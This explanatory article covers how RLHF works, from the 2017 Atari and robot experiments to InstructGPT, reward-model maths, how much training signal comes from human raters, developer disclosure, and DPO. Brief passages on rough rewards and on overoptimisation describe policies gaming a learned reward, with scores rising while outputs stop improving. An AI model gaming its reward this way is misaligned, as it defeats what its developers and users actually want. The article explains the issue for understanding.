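# Human feedback and learned reward models: how they share the work of preference-based AI training

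## How does training on human preferences work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Raters (hired contractors, experts or ordinary users) compare two outputs and pick the better one. Developers use a collection of these choices to train a separate reward model to give any output a score that predicts what raters would prefer. They then train the AI system to produce outputs with high scores.

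Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, using video games and simulated robots. OpenAI began applying it to language models in 2019 and credited it when releasing ChatGPT in 2022. Developers have since added other training stages around it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that follows a language model's initial training on internet text into three kinds: imitation of good answers, tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF is the dominant method for tuning on preferences.

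### Reinforcement learning without a reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert introduces it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step, the thermostat measures the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The designer writes only this reward and doesn't program the policy, which is the rule that picks "on" or "off" for a given temperature. At first the policy is more or less random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, the training algorithm makes rewarded actions more likely, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm.

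A language model fits the same scheme, with some simplifications. The user types a prompt and the model writes a response. The model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. In the usual setup, the whole response counts as a single action and receives a single reward at the end. The next prompt comes from a list and doesn't depend on what the model just wrote. The policy starts as a model that can already write, rather than a random one, so careless training can damage it.

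The thermostat's reward takes one line to write, but nobody knows how to write a reward for much of what people want from AI systems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is not clear which function. A rough approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person who wrote it wanted. Even when someone can write a reward, the result may disappoint. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated robot do a backflip. The robot did flip, but much less elegantly than one that had learned from human judgements alone.

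A person could instead demonstrate the behaviour for the system to imitate, but hardly anyone could steer a many-jointed machine with an inhuman body through a backflip. A person could also watch the system and give the reward directly, but reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and someone would have to watch all of it. Learning the reward avoids both difficulties. A person only has to recognise good behaviour in a small sample, because the reward model extends those judgements to everything else.

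The idea is older than the 2017 work. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) describes a system, also called TAMER, that learned to play Tetris from a trainer who watched it play and signaled approval or disapproval. The program fitted a model to those signals and made the moves with the highest predicted approval. By its third game, it was clearing more than 50 lines on average. It looked no further ahead than the next signal. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) justifies this by arguing that an attentive trainer has already taken an action's long-term effects into account.

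### Why raters compare

TAMER's trainers in effect gave scores. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons, mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In their early experiments, people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when they had to give an absolute number, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. People don't need a scale to say which of two options is better, whereas with scores, one rater's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5, and the same rater's idea of a 7 can drift over an afternoon.

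Human inconsistency may not be the only reason comparisons work better than scores, and the advantage depends partly on the task. Christiano and colleagues also ran a test in which a program, rather than people, supplied the exact true reward for each piece of behaviour, and the reward model had to predict that number. Comparisons still worked much better on the simulated robots. The researchers attribute this to rewards in those tasks varying a great deal in size, which makes them hard to predict. On Atari games, where they had reduced the rewards to little more than a plus or minus sign, scores did better in some games and comparisons in others.

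Choosing between two candidate answers is also often much easier than composing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity, there is rarely one correct response that somebody could write out in advance.

A simple comparison doesn't record how much better the preferred response was. Some developers ask raters for this too, and Lambert shows rating forms with five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". But in the early Anthropic work that used the eight-step form, as in other projects, the researchers reduced the answers to a plain A or B before training the reward model.

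### The training loop

The 2017 system has two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and three processes that run side by side.

In one process, the policy acts in a game or physics simulator while a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible. The reward at each moment is the reward model's prediction, and the policy never receives the game's own score.

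Meanwhile, the software cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from the recorded behaviour and sends them to a rater, who can answer left, right, tie or can't tell. Raters took three to five seconds per answer on average. The software records a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards "can't tell" answers. Christiano and colleagues trained three copies of the reward model on different random samples of the comparisons, then chose the pairs on which the copies disagreed most. They call this method a crude approximation, and it made the results worse in some tasks.

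The remaining process refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far. The policy then trains on the reward model's new predictions. Its behavior changes slightly as a result, so it produces new clips.

This cycle makes the small sample workable. At first the policy moves erratically, and raters can only indicate which attempt is less bad. Once it can stand or steer, raters see better behaviour, and the reward model can learn the distinctions that matter at that level. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the results were poor. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes the design as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it.

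The researchers set the goal in ordinary English. They told raters to look at both clips and "select the one in which better things happen", then explained what better meant. For a hopping robot, raters were to judge movement to the right first and use height to break ties. For Atari, they had to play the game themselves for five minutes before judging any clips. So although nobody wrote a reward function for the system to learn from, the researchers did write down what to reward, and raters applied those instructions in thousands of small decisions.

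### From choices to scores

A comparison is a choice between two things and a reward is a number. To get from one to the other, developers make an assumption about how choices come about, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model every output has a score, and the chance that a rater prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

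P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two responses to it, and r(x, A) is the reward model's score for A. The logistic function σ turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. In their system, a clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards for all its steps, so judgements about whole clips train a reward for each step. Language models normally get one score for the whole response.

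Fitting the reward model then means adjusting its parameters, written θ, to make this loss as small as possible:

loss(θ) = − average of log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) )

The average is over all the comparisons in the data. In each comparison, w is the response the rater preferred and l is the other one. The logarithm is natural, and r now stands for the reward model with parameters θ. The expression after "log" is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and it grows as the probability falls.

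Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73%. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training pushes the scores further apart with a strength of 0.27, the slope of the loss at that point. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes the scores together with a strength of 0.73. If raters choose A in 73 cases out of 100, these effects cancel out and the gap stays the same. If they choose A more often, the gap widens.

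Adding 5 to both scores makes them 6.2 and 5.2. The difference is still 1.0, so the prediction is still 73% and the two possible losses are still 0.31 and 1.31. The two versions of the reward model could not be told apart by any number of comparisons. As Liu and colleagues put it in statistical terms, pairwise data can identify only differences in reward.

The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a score alone does not show whether a response is good. Raters who see two wrong answers will still usually prefer one, and Lambert notes that reward models learn from these pairs too. Developers set the zero by convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0. A score of 2 is still a comparison, meaning that the reward model predicts the summary is well above the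 typical human-written one.

Raters choose between responses to the same prompt, so the loss depends only on the differences between scores within each prompt. Adding 5 points to every response to a cooking question, and none to responses to a tax question, would not change it. In practice a single network scores both, and its scores may well be comparable across topics, but training on these comparisons does not guarantee that.

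The gap between two responses' scores reflects how consistently raters choose one over the other, rather than how much better it is. A slightly better answer will score well above the alternative if every rater notices its advantage, while a far better answer will score barely higher if half the raters miss what makes it better.

The Bradley-Terry model is an approximation. It predicts that the chance of a rater preferring the lower-scoring clip shrinks towards zero as the gap in scores grows, but a person working quickly will sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted the model in 2017 by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, no predicted probability can exceed 95%, and the 73% in the example becomes 71%.

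### What the 2017 experiments found

To test whether a learned reward could replace a real one, Christiano and colleagues began with tasks that already had a reward. They hid it from the system during training and used it to grade the result. To avoid leaking the reward, they blacked out the score on the Atari screens and stopped ending episodes when a robot fell over, since the ending would have shown that falling was bad. For most tasks, the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. In parallel runs, a program replaced the raters and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Comparing the two sets of runs shows how much of any shortfall came from human error.

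On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk or keeping a pendulum upright, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's perfect answers, except with a four-legged robot called Ant, where human answers did clearly better. Raters had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided the learning better than the true reward's own bonus for standing. With 1,400 of the program's answers, the system did slightly better on average than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually leads up to success.

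Results were mixed on seven Atari games, each with 5,500 human comparisons. On most of them, human answers worked about as well as the same number of perfect answers or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer perfect answers. Perfect answers brought the system to or near the level of ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider, Pong, Seaquest and Qbert, but never to that level on SpaceInvaders or Breakout. With human raters, the system could not get past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because a clip of a second or two from that game is hard to judge. On the driving game Enduro, the system with human raters beat the standard algorithm that the team had used for comparison. Random exploration seldom gets a car past its rivals, so the game's own reward gives a learner little to learn from, but raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Leike and colleagues, all three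 of whom worked on the experiments, put the worst results more bluntly than the paper does, saying that the method "failed to work at all" on a couple of games, like Qbert and Breakout.

The backflip tested the method on the kind of task it was meant for, one with no official reward. The hopping robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI reports that the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience over the same period. A running robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and the Enduro driver learned from 1,300 to stay level with the other cars, even though the game rewards passing them.

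The robotics result is the firmest of these, because there was a true reward to measure it against. Even so, each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, while the others average three or five, and an author did the rating for two of the eight robots. The backflip had no true reward to measure against. The authors supplied the comparisons and published videos for others to judge. Anyone who watches can see that the robot flips, so the videos are reasonable evidence for a feat of this kind, but video would be much weaker evidence for a behaviour whose quality is hard to see.

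### The version for language models

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summaries of Reddit posts a year later. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that others then copied, which was used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The recipe has three steps.

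The first is demonstration, in which contractors write good responses to a set of prompts and the developers train the language model to imitate them. A model trained only on internet text tends to continue a question with more text of the same sort, and imitation teaches it to answer instead. The later stages all start from the resulting model. Developers also keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference policy, to measure how far later training has moved the model.

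Next, the model writes several responses to the same prompt and a contractor ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed between four and nine responses at a time, because one ranking contains many comparisons. Four responses make 6 pairs, and nine make 36. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one pool, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted its training data too closely to predict new choices well. Keeping the pairs from each prompt together fixed this. The reward model is itself a language model. The developers take the model from the demonstration step and replace its final layer, which outputs words, with one that outputs a single number.

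The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, and the reward model scores it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes responses that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable, keeping each change small. No human rater judges these responses, so the scores reflect human judgment only through the reward model.

In principle, developers can repeat the comparisons and the reinforcement learning as often as they like, using new responses from the latest policy each time. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons were between responses from models trained to imitate demonstrations but not yet with reinforcement learning. Their process was therefore closer to a sequence of steps than to the tight loop used in 2017.

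This makes it riskier to let the policy chase the score wherever it leads, because the reward model has seen only certain kinds of text. So the policy does not train on the bare score. It trains on the score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

In this formula, y is the policy's response to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that response. π(y | x) is the response's probability under the current policy, π₀(y | x) is its probability under the reference policy, and β is a positive number that the developers choose to set the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy, the ratio is 10, and its natural logarithm is about 2.3. With β at 0.1, the response loses 0.23 points, so a score of 1.2 becomes a reward of 0.97. If the probability has not changed, the ratio is 1, its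 logarithm is 0, and there is no penalty.

Averaged over the responses that the policy itself writes, the logarithm of this ratio is the KL divergence (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Training as a whole therefore looks for the policy π that makes the following as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

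where the average runs over the prompts in the training set and the policy's responses to them. With a large β the policy stays close to the model that imitated demonstrations. With a small β it can go further in pursuit of a higher score.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing into a single way of answering, and it keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores deserve some trust. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they asked raters to judge only style, such as how positive a passage sounded. They expected that a policy trained for positive sentiment with no constraint would write incoherently. The text's readability came from the reference policy, since the raters weren't asked to judge it.

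The scores' lack of a fixed zero point does no harm here, because adding 5 to every score raises the reward of all responses equally. The scale of the scores does matter, since doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to a fixed mean and spread. They still found that two runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances from the reference policy, so in some experiments they chose a target distance and had the software adjust β until the policy reached it.

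Even with the penalty, Ouyang and colleagues saw their models get worse at some standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They recovered most of the lost performance by mixing some of the original training on internet text into the reinforcement learning.

Training on human preferences worked, as judged by the raters. In the summarisation experiments, people preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated examples. Raters also preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. A model trained on a group's preferences might be expected to do well with that group, so Ouyang and colleagues also hired raters who had supplied none of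 the training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

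## How much of the training signal comes from people?

Christiano and colleagues described the human part of their 2017 system in two very different ways. In their abstract, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. In an appendix, human feedback was the system's "only guidance about what it ought to do". Both statements are true, because they answer different questions. Someone who asks how much of the training signal is human might mean any of these:

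- What share of the system's outputs does a person see?
- What share of the rewards behind the policy's training updates does a person set?
- What share of the information about what is wanted comes from people?

The thermostat from the previous section shows how these can differ. People see none of its actions and set none of its individual rewards, which a program calculates, but everything it learns about its goal comes from the designer who chose 70°F. If a bored rater instead watched every action and always pressed "good", a person would set every reward, but the system would learn nothing about what anybody wants.

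### Atari games in 2017

For each Atari game, raters compared 5,500 pairs of 25-timestep clips, so they saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million timesteps that the policy played. That is 0.55%, or about five hours of video out of more than 900 hours of play.

The reward model supplied all of the policy's rewards, even for moments that a rater had watched. The learning algorithm updated the policy every 80 timesteps (five from each of 16 copies of the game running side by side), or about 625,000 times in a run.

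Yet the information about the goal came from people. Both networks started untrained and the researchers had hidden the score, so the policy had no other indication that it should shoot enemy ships or keep the ball in play. The researchers' written instructions count as human information too, since the raters worked from them. The reward model processed about one comparison for every 10 timesteps of play, or 5 million in a run, so it must have gone over each comparison about 900 times on average.

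The reduction in human effort depends on how you measure it. Raters saw about one timestep in 180 but made only one judgement for every 9,000. Christiano and colleagues report a roughly 1,000-fold reduction, which lies between the two.

The researchers estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing (a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor) and about $36 for labour (five hours at the US minimum wage). Labour therefore made up almost 60% of the cost, even though people saw only about half a percent of the play. The researchers concluded that using still fewer comparisons would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost about as much as labour. The $36 is notional and leaves out the time the researchers spent writing instructions and managing contractors.

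### InstructGPT in 2022

The usual picture of RLHF, in which a reward model learns from a few human judgements to score a vast number of outputs, fits the Atari experiments well but InstructGPT much less well.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked responses to 33,207 prompts to produce training data for the reward model. Customers wrote 26,584 of these prompts and contractors wrote the other 6,623. The contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, or between 133,000 and 299,000 responses in total, which make between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairwise comparisons. The paper doesn't give an exact total, but it describes the number of ranked pairs as an order of magnitude larger than the number of prompts, which suggests a few hundred thousand. The researchers dropped ties, so they used somewhat fewer.

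The reinforcement learning stage used 31,144 customer prompts with no human labels. The policy went through 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one response, so it answered each prompt about eight times. The number of human comparisons may therefore be similar to the number of episodes, and may well be higher. Even so, the reward model supplied the preference reward in every episode.

If the responses that contractors ranked are pooled with those generated while training one policy by reinforcement learning, people saw between 34% and 54% of the total. This share falls when the same human data is used to train more policies. Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model to train policies of three sizes, each for 256,000 episodes. Counting all three lowers the share to between 15% and 28%, although the contractors did no extra work. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow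 instructions* (2022), the company then offered customers updated models trained on the same human feedback, so the share fell further.

In the demonstration step, every update trained the model toward a response that a contractor had written. During reinforcement learning, the researchers also mixed in about eight examples of internet text for every episode, or roughly 2 million in all. People wrote most of that text too, but not to teach an AI system how to answer.

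### How much a ranking can tell a model

The number of comparisons is a poor measure of how much information people supplied. A plain choice between two responses carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons but carries far fewer than 36 bits, because many of the comparisons follow from others. A rater who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. Nine responses can be ordered in 9! = 362,880 ways, and identifying one order takes log₂(362,880), or about 18.5 bits. Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, which takes about 4.6 bits. If every prompt had nine responses and there were no ties, all 33,207 rankings would hold at most 613,000 bits, or 77 kilobytes, about the size of 13,000 words of plain text. The real amount is lower because some choices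 were predictable and others were mistakes.

The reward model can't add to the information that the rankings contain about the raters. It calculates its scores from what it learned from the rankings, the text being scored, and whatever it learned in earlier training. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, processing data can't increase the information they hold about their source. Another million episodes might bring the policy closer to what the reward model already rewards, but they would add no information about what the raters prefer.

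What the model learned beforehand is hard to count. The Atari networks were trained from scratch, whereas a reward model for text starts as a language model already trained on a large part of the internet. OpenAI said its fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data used in the initial training, and that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. If information about what is wanted includes knowing what a polite reply or a clear summary looks like, most of it came from internet text and the contractors added a little. But the contractors and the people instructing them supplied most of it if it means only knowing which of the many things GPT-3 could write OpenAI wanted. This narrower meaning seems closer to what people care about when they ask who decided how a system behaves, but there is no agreed way to express either as a percentage.

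OpenAI says the contractors shared this role with its researchers and customers. The researchers guided the contractors through written instructions, feedback on particular examples and informal conversations. They told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, then reversed that order for the final evaluations. A one-sentence instruction like this can change every ranking in which the criteria conflict, but it doesn't add to the number of comparisons.

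### An algorithm that samples many responses and asks about few

In the 2017 system and InstructGPT, the reward model scored whatever the policy produced. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind algorithm designed to get more out of each choice. The algorithm also uses the reward model to pick which responses the policy should learn from. It works online, updating both the reward model and the policy after each small batch of choices.

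One round goes like this:

1. The policy, a language model with 9 billion parameters, writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The algorithm picks two of the 16 responses for each prompt and asks which is better. This yields 64 choices, and the reward model trains on them.
3. For each prompt, the policy trains on two pairs of responses. One is the pair from the question, and the other consists of the responses with the highest and lowest scores. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders, which makes 256 ordered pairs.
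4. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts. Nobody judges any of these. The reward model's scores determine two pairs per prompt, and the policy trains on both in both orders, which makes another 256.

In total, the policy writes 2,048 responses and receives 512 training signals, 8 for every choice. Half of the signals mirror the other half, so there are only four pairs per choice. A rater would see 128 of the responses, about 6%.

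For an ordered pair, the signal that makes the first response more or less probable is

signal = p − ½ + ε

where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater would prefer the first response to the second, and ε is a small positive constant that keeps performance from collapsing late in training. The choice itself doesn't appear in the formula, even when the pair is one that was just judged. Suppose the reward model gives response A a 73% chance of beating B, and the rater picks B. The reward model trains on that choice first, and its estimate drops to, say, 70%. Leaving out ε, the signal for A is then +0.20 and the signal for B is −0.20, so the policy becomes more likely to write the response that the rater has just rejected. This may be the right thing to do, since one choice can be a slip and the 70% reflects all the earlier choices too. But it shows how indirect a rater's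 influence is, even on the outputs the rater sees.

No human raters took part in these experiments. Asghari and colleagues simulated the choices with another reward model, which they based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair of outputs, it calculated a preference probability with the Bradley-Terry model, and the software then drew a choice at random with that probability. The 6% is therefore the share of outputs that people would see if raters replaced the simulator. The information about human preferences came from the feedback used to train the simulator, and the paper gives no figure for the amount.

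| System | Outputs that people judged | Policy's preference rewards that people set directly | Where the information about what was wanted came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games (Christiano and colleagues) | about 0.5% | none | raters and the researchers instructing them |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 34–54%, for one policy | none | raters, researchers and customers, on top of internet text |
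| Online algorithm (Asghari and colleagues) | none (about 6% with real raters) | none | earlier human feedback, on top of the language models' initial training |

The ranking of the systems depends on the measure. InstructGPT relied on people far more than the Atari players did when measured by the outputs people judged, but less when measured by the source of the information. The Atari players learned their goals only from human judgements, while InstructGPT started from a model trained on a great deal of text. The share of rewards that people set directly doesn't distinguish the systems, because it is zero whenever the policy gets its rewards from a reward model, whether the raters made 5,500 comparisons or a million.

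### What developers disclose

Any such count depends on what developers publish, and the most detailed figures for a widely used language model are now dated. Meta reported in *Llama 2* (2023) that its annotators had made 1,418,091 comparisons. The annotators wrote the prompts and marked how much better the preferred response was on a four-step scale. Meta used these steps in training by requiring a wider gap in scores where the annotator had seen a bigger difference, while some other developers reduced such answers to A or B. Two responses and four steps give eight possible answers, so each judgement could carry up to three bits, compared with one bit for a choice between A and B.

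Meta added public datasets, which brought the total to 2,919,326 comparisons. This total is less informative than it looks, because more than a million of the comparisons came from a dataset named after the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and 33,139 came from one labelled "Synthetic GPT-J", after a language model, although the table's title calls all of it human preference data.

Meta's own comparisons far outnumbered the responses its models wrote during PPO. Each model trained for 200 to 400 rounds of 512 responses, or about 102,000 to 205,000 in total, which makes between 7 and 14 comparisons for each response. However, Meta relied at least as much on rejection sampling, in which the policy writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model selects the best, and the policy learns to imitate it. A full count would include those responses too, which could change the ratio a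 good deal.

Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its later flagship model, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Other companies are not much more open. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates AI developers annually, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may be because the index had new questions and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

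OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures under a California law, AB 2013, show that human evaluators contributed data, but not how many comparisons they made. Since January 2026, the law has required developers to post documentation about their training data. The law firm Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) lists the number of data points among the 12 items that developers must cover. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers may give estimates for datasets that keep changing. But the law asks only for a "high-level summary". According to a review by another law firm, Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic give only general categories of data, including data from human evaluators, and identify no specific datasets.

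Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent releases of human preferences are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. The proportion of human judgements to AI feedback in the training of the latest models is unknown.

Prices give a rough idea of scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook and not a strong authority on the market, suggests $2 to $5 for a human comparison and a final dataset of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs. Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example of a smaller data contract, delivered over six weeks. At the handbook's prices, that would buy 100,000 to 250,000 comparisons, which is within its suggested range. The 2017 estimate is less than one cent per comparison, but that was for choosing between two very short video clips at the minimum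 wage. Spending is also an unreliable measure of how much data a model uses. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that they never used in their final models.

Researchers who build reward models often publish the size of their datasets, but a preference pair need not contain a human preference. *RightDiff* (2026) was trained on about 109,000 pairs from four public sources. One is HelpSteer3, for which professional annotators made the choices and explained them in writing. Another pairs working programs with copies that contain deliberate bugs, so nobody has to judge which is better. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes an RLHF dataset built without human annotators. Human labels can also reflect more than the annotator's own judgment. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators working under the full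 procedure could consult search engines and leading language models, and the researchers found that extra information and tools improved the annotations. To work out how much people contributed, an outsider would need to know the number of pairs, who or what made each choice, and with what help.

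## Could the reward model be left out?

In RLHF, raters' choices affect the policy only through the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train the policy directly on the comparisons. The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Training only adjusts the probabilities the policy gives to responses already in the dataset, and the policy writes no new ones.

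### The derivation

DPO has the same goal as RLHF, which is to find the policy π that makes this as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is again the reference policy and β the strength of the KL penalty. The best policy for this goal has a known formula:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

It takes the reference policy's probability for each response and multiplies it by the exponential of the reward divided by β. Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible response to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, use the formula to replace r(x, y) in the goal. For each prompt, the goal becomes

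β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best choice for π is π\*.

Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a language model, because there are far too many possible responses. In RLHF, the policy moves towards π\* by trial and error instead. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward:

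r(x, y) = β · log( π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Every policy therefore implies a reward, the one for which it would be the best policy. A response has a high implied reward if the policy makes it more probable than the reference policy does.

The last step is to put this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss from the first section, which depends only on the difference between two responses to the same prompt. Both responses have the same Z(x), so it cancels. With the policy in training, π, in place of π\*, the loss is

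loss(π) = − average of log σ( β · log( π(w | x) / π₀(w | x) ) − β · log( π(l | x) / π₀(l | x) ) )

where w and l are again the preferred and the rejected response. Developers can calculate all of this from the probabilities that two models give to existing text.

### What one comparison does

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B a probability of 10% each, and all other responses share the remaining 80%. Real responses are far less probable, but only the ratios matter here. Let β be 0.5. At the start the policy is identical to the reference policy, so both implied rewards are 0 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%.

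The rater picks A. The update raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B. Its strength is β times the probability that the policy had implied for the opposite choice, or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After several updates, A might have a probability of 20% and B 5%. A's implied reward is then 0.5 × log 2 = 0.35 and B's is −0.35. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A has risen to 67%, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.41, and the strength of the next update has dropped to 0.17. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

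The loss would be the same if A had fallen to 4% and B to 1%, because A would still have gained on B by a factor of four. But responses that nobody compared would then have 95% of the probability instead of 75%.

### Does this give people a larger share?

By one of the previous section's measures, leaving out the reward model gives people a more direct role in training the policy. In the systems compared there, people directly set none of the policy's preference rewards. With DPO, every update is based on a labelled pair, and if a person made the choice, the update pushes the policy towards the response that person chose. But the policy learns from the same comparisons that would otherwise have trained a reward model, so it gets no extra information about what people want.

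DPO and RLHF also train the policy on labels for different outputs. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between DPO's real preference labels on a fixed set of responses and RLHF's reward-model labels on whatever the policy currently writes. The fixed responses often come from another model. For their summarisation experiment, Rafailov and colleagues reused Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of another model's summaries. In such cases, how the trained policy responds to new prompts depends on how it extrapolates from pairs it didn't write.

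The labels don't have to come from people either. In the first DPO experiment, a program that classifies the sentiment of film reviews supplied them. *OffSeeker* (2026), which describes a system for research tasks, used DPO to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. A model attempted each task several times, and pairing its two highest-scoring attempts with its two lowest-scoring ones gave about 21,000 pairs.

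### Overoptimisation without a reward model

When developers train a policy too hard against a reward model, the score keeps rising after the outputs have stopped improving. This problem persists without a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven settings of β. GPT-4 then compared their summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. When the penalty for moving away was weak, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of the data and then got worse.

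The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest held up better. IPO, a related method, was less prone to the problem. Its loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the two implied rewards, whereas the DPO loss always falls a little more as the gap widens.

The problem, according to the 2024 paper, is that very different policies can minimize the DPO loss. For example, a prompt might have only three possible responses, with two comparisons in the data. One rater preferred the first response to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. The loss is at its minimum if the policy produces each of these two responses half the time, but also if it always produces the third, which nobody has judged. A reward model can also be wrong about the third response, but in RLHF the KL penalty applies to what the policy actually produces, so it discourages the policy from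 drifting toward that response.

This makes it hard to know when to stop training. He and colleagues found, in a test on dialogue data, that a model trained with DPO kept getting better at predicting choices it hadn't seen even after its win rate against the reference policy had begun to fall. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports that stopping at the lowest loss on held-out data also yields an inferior model.

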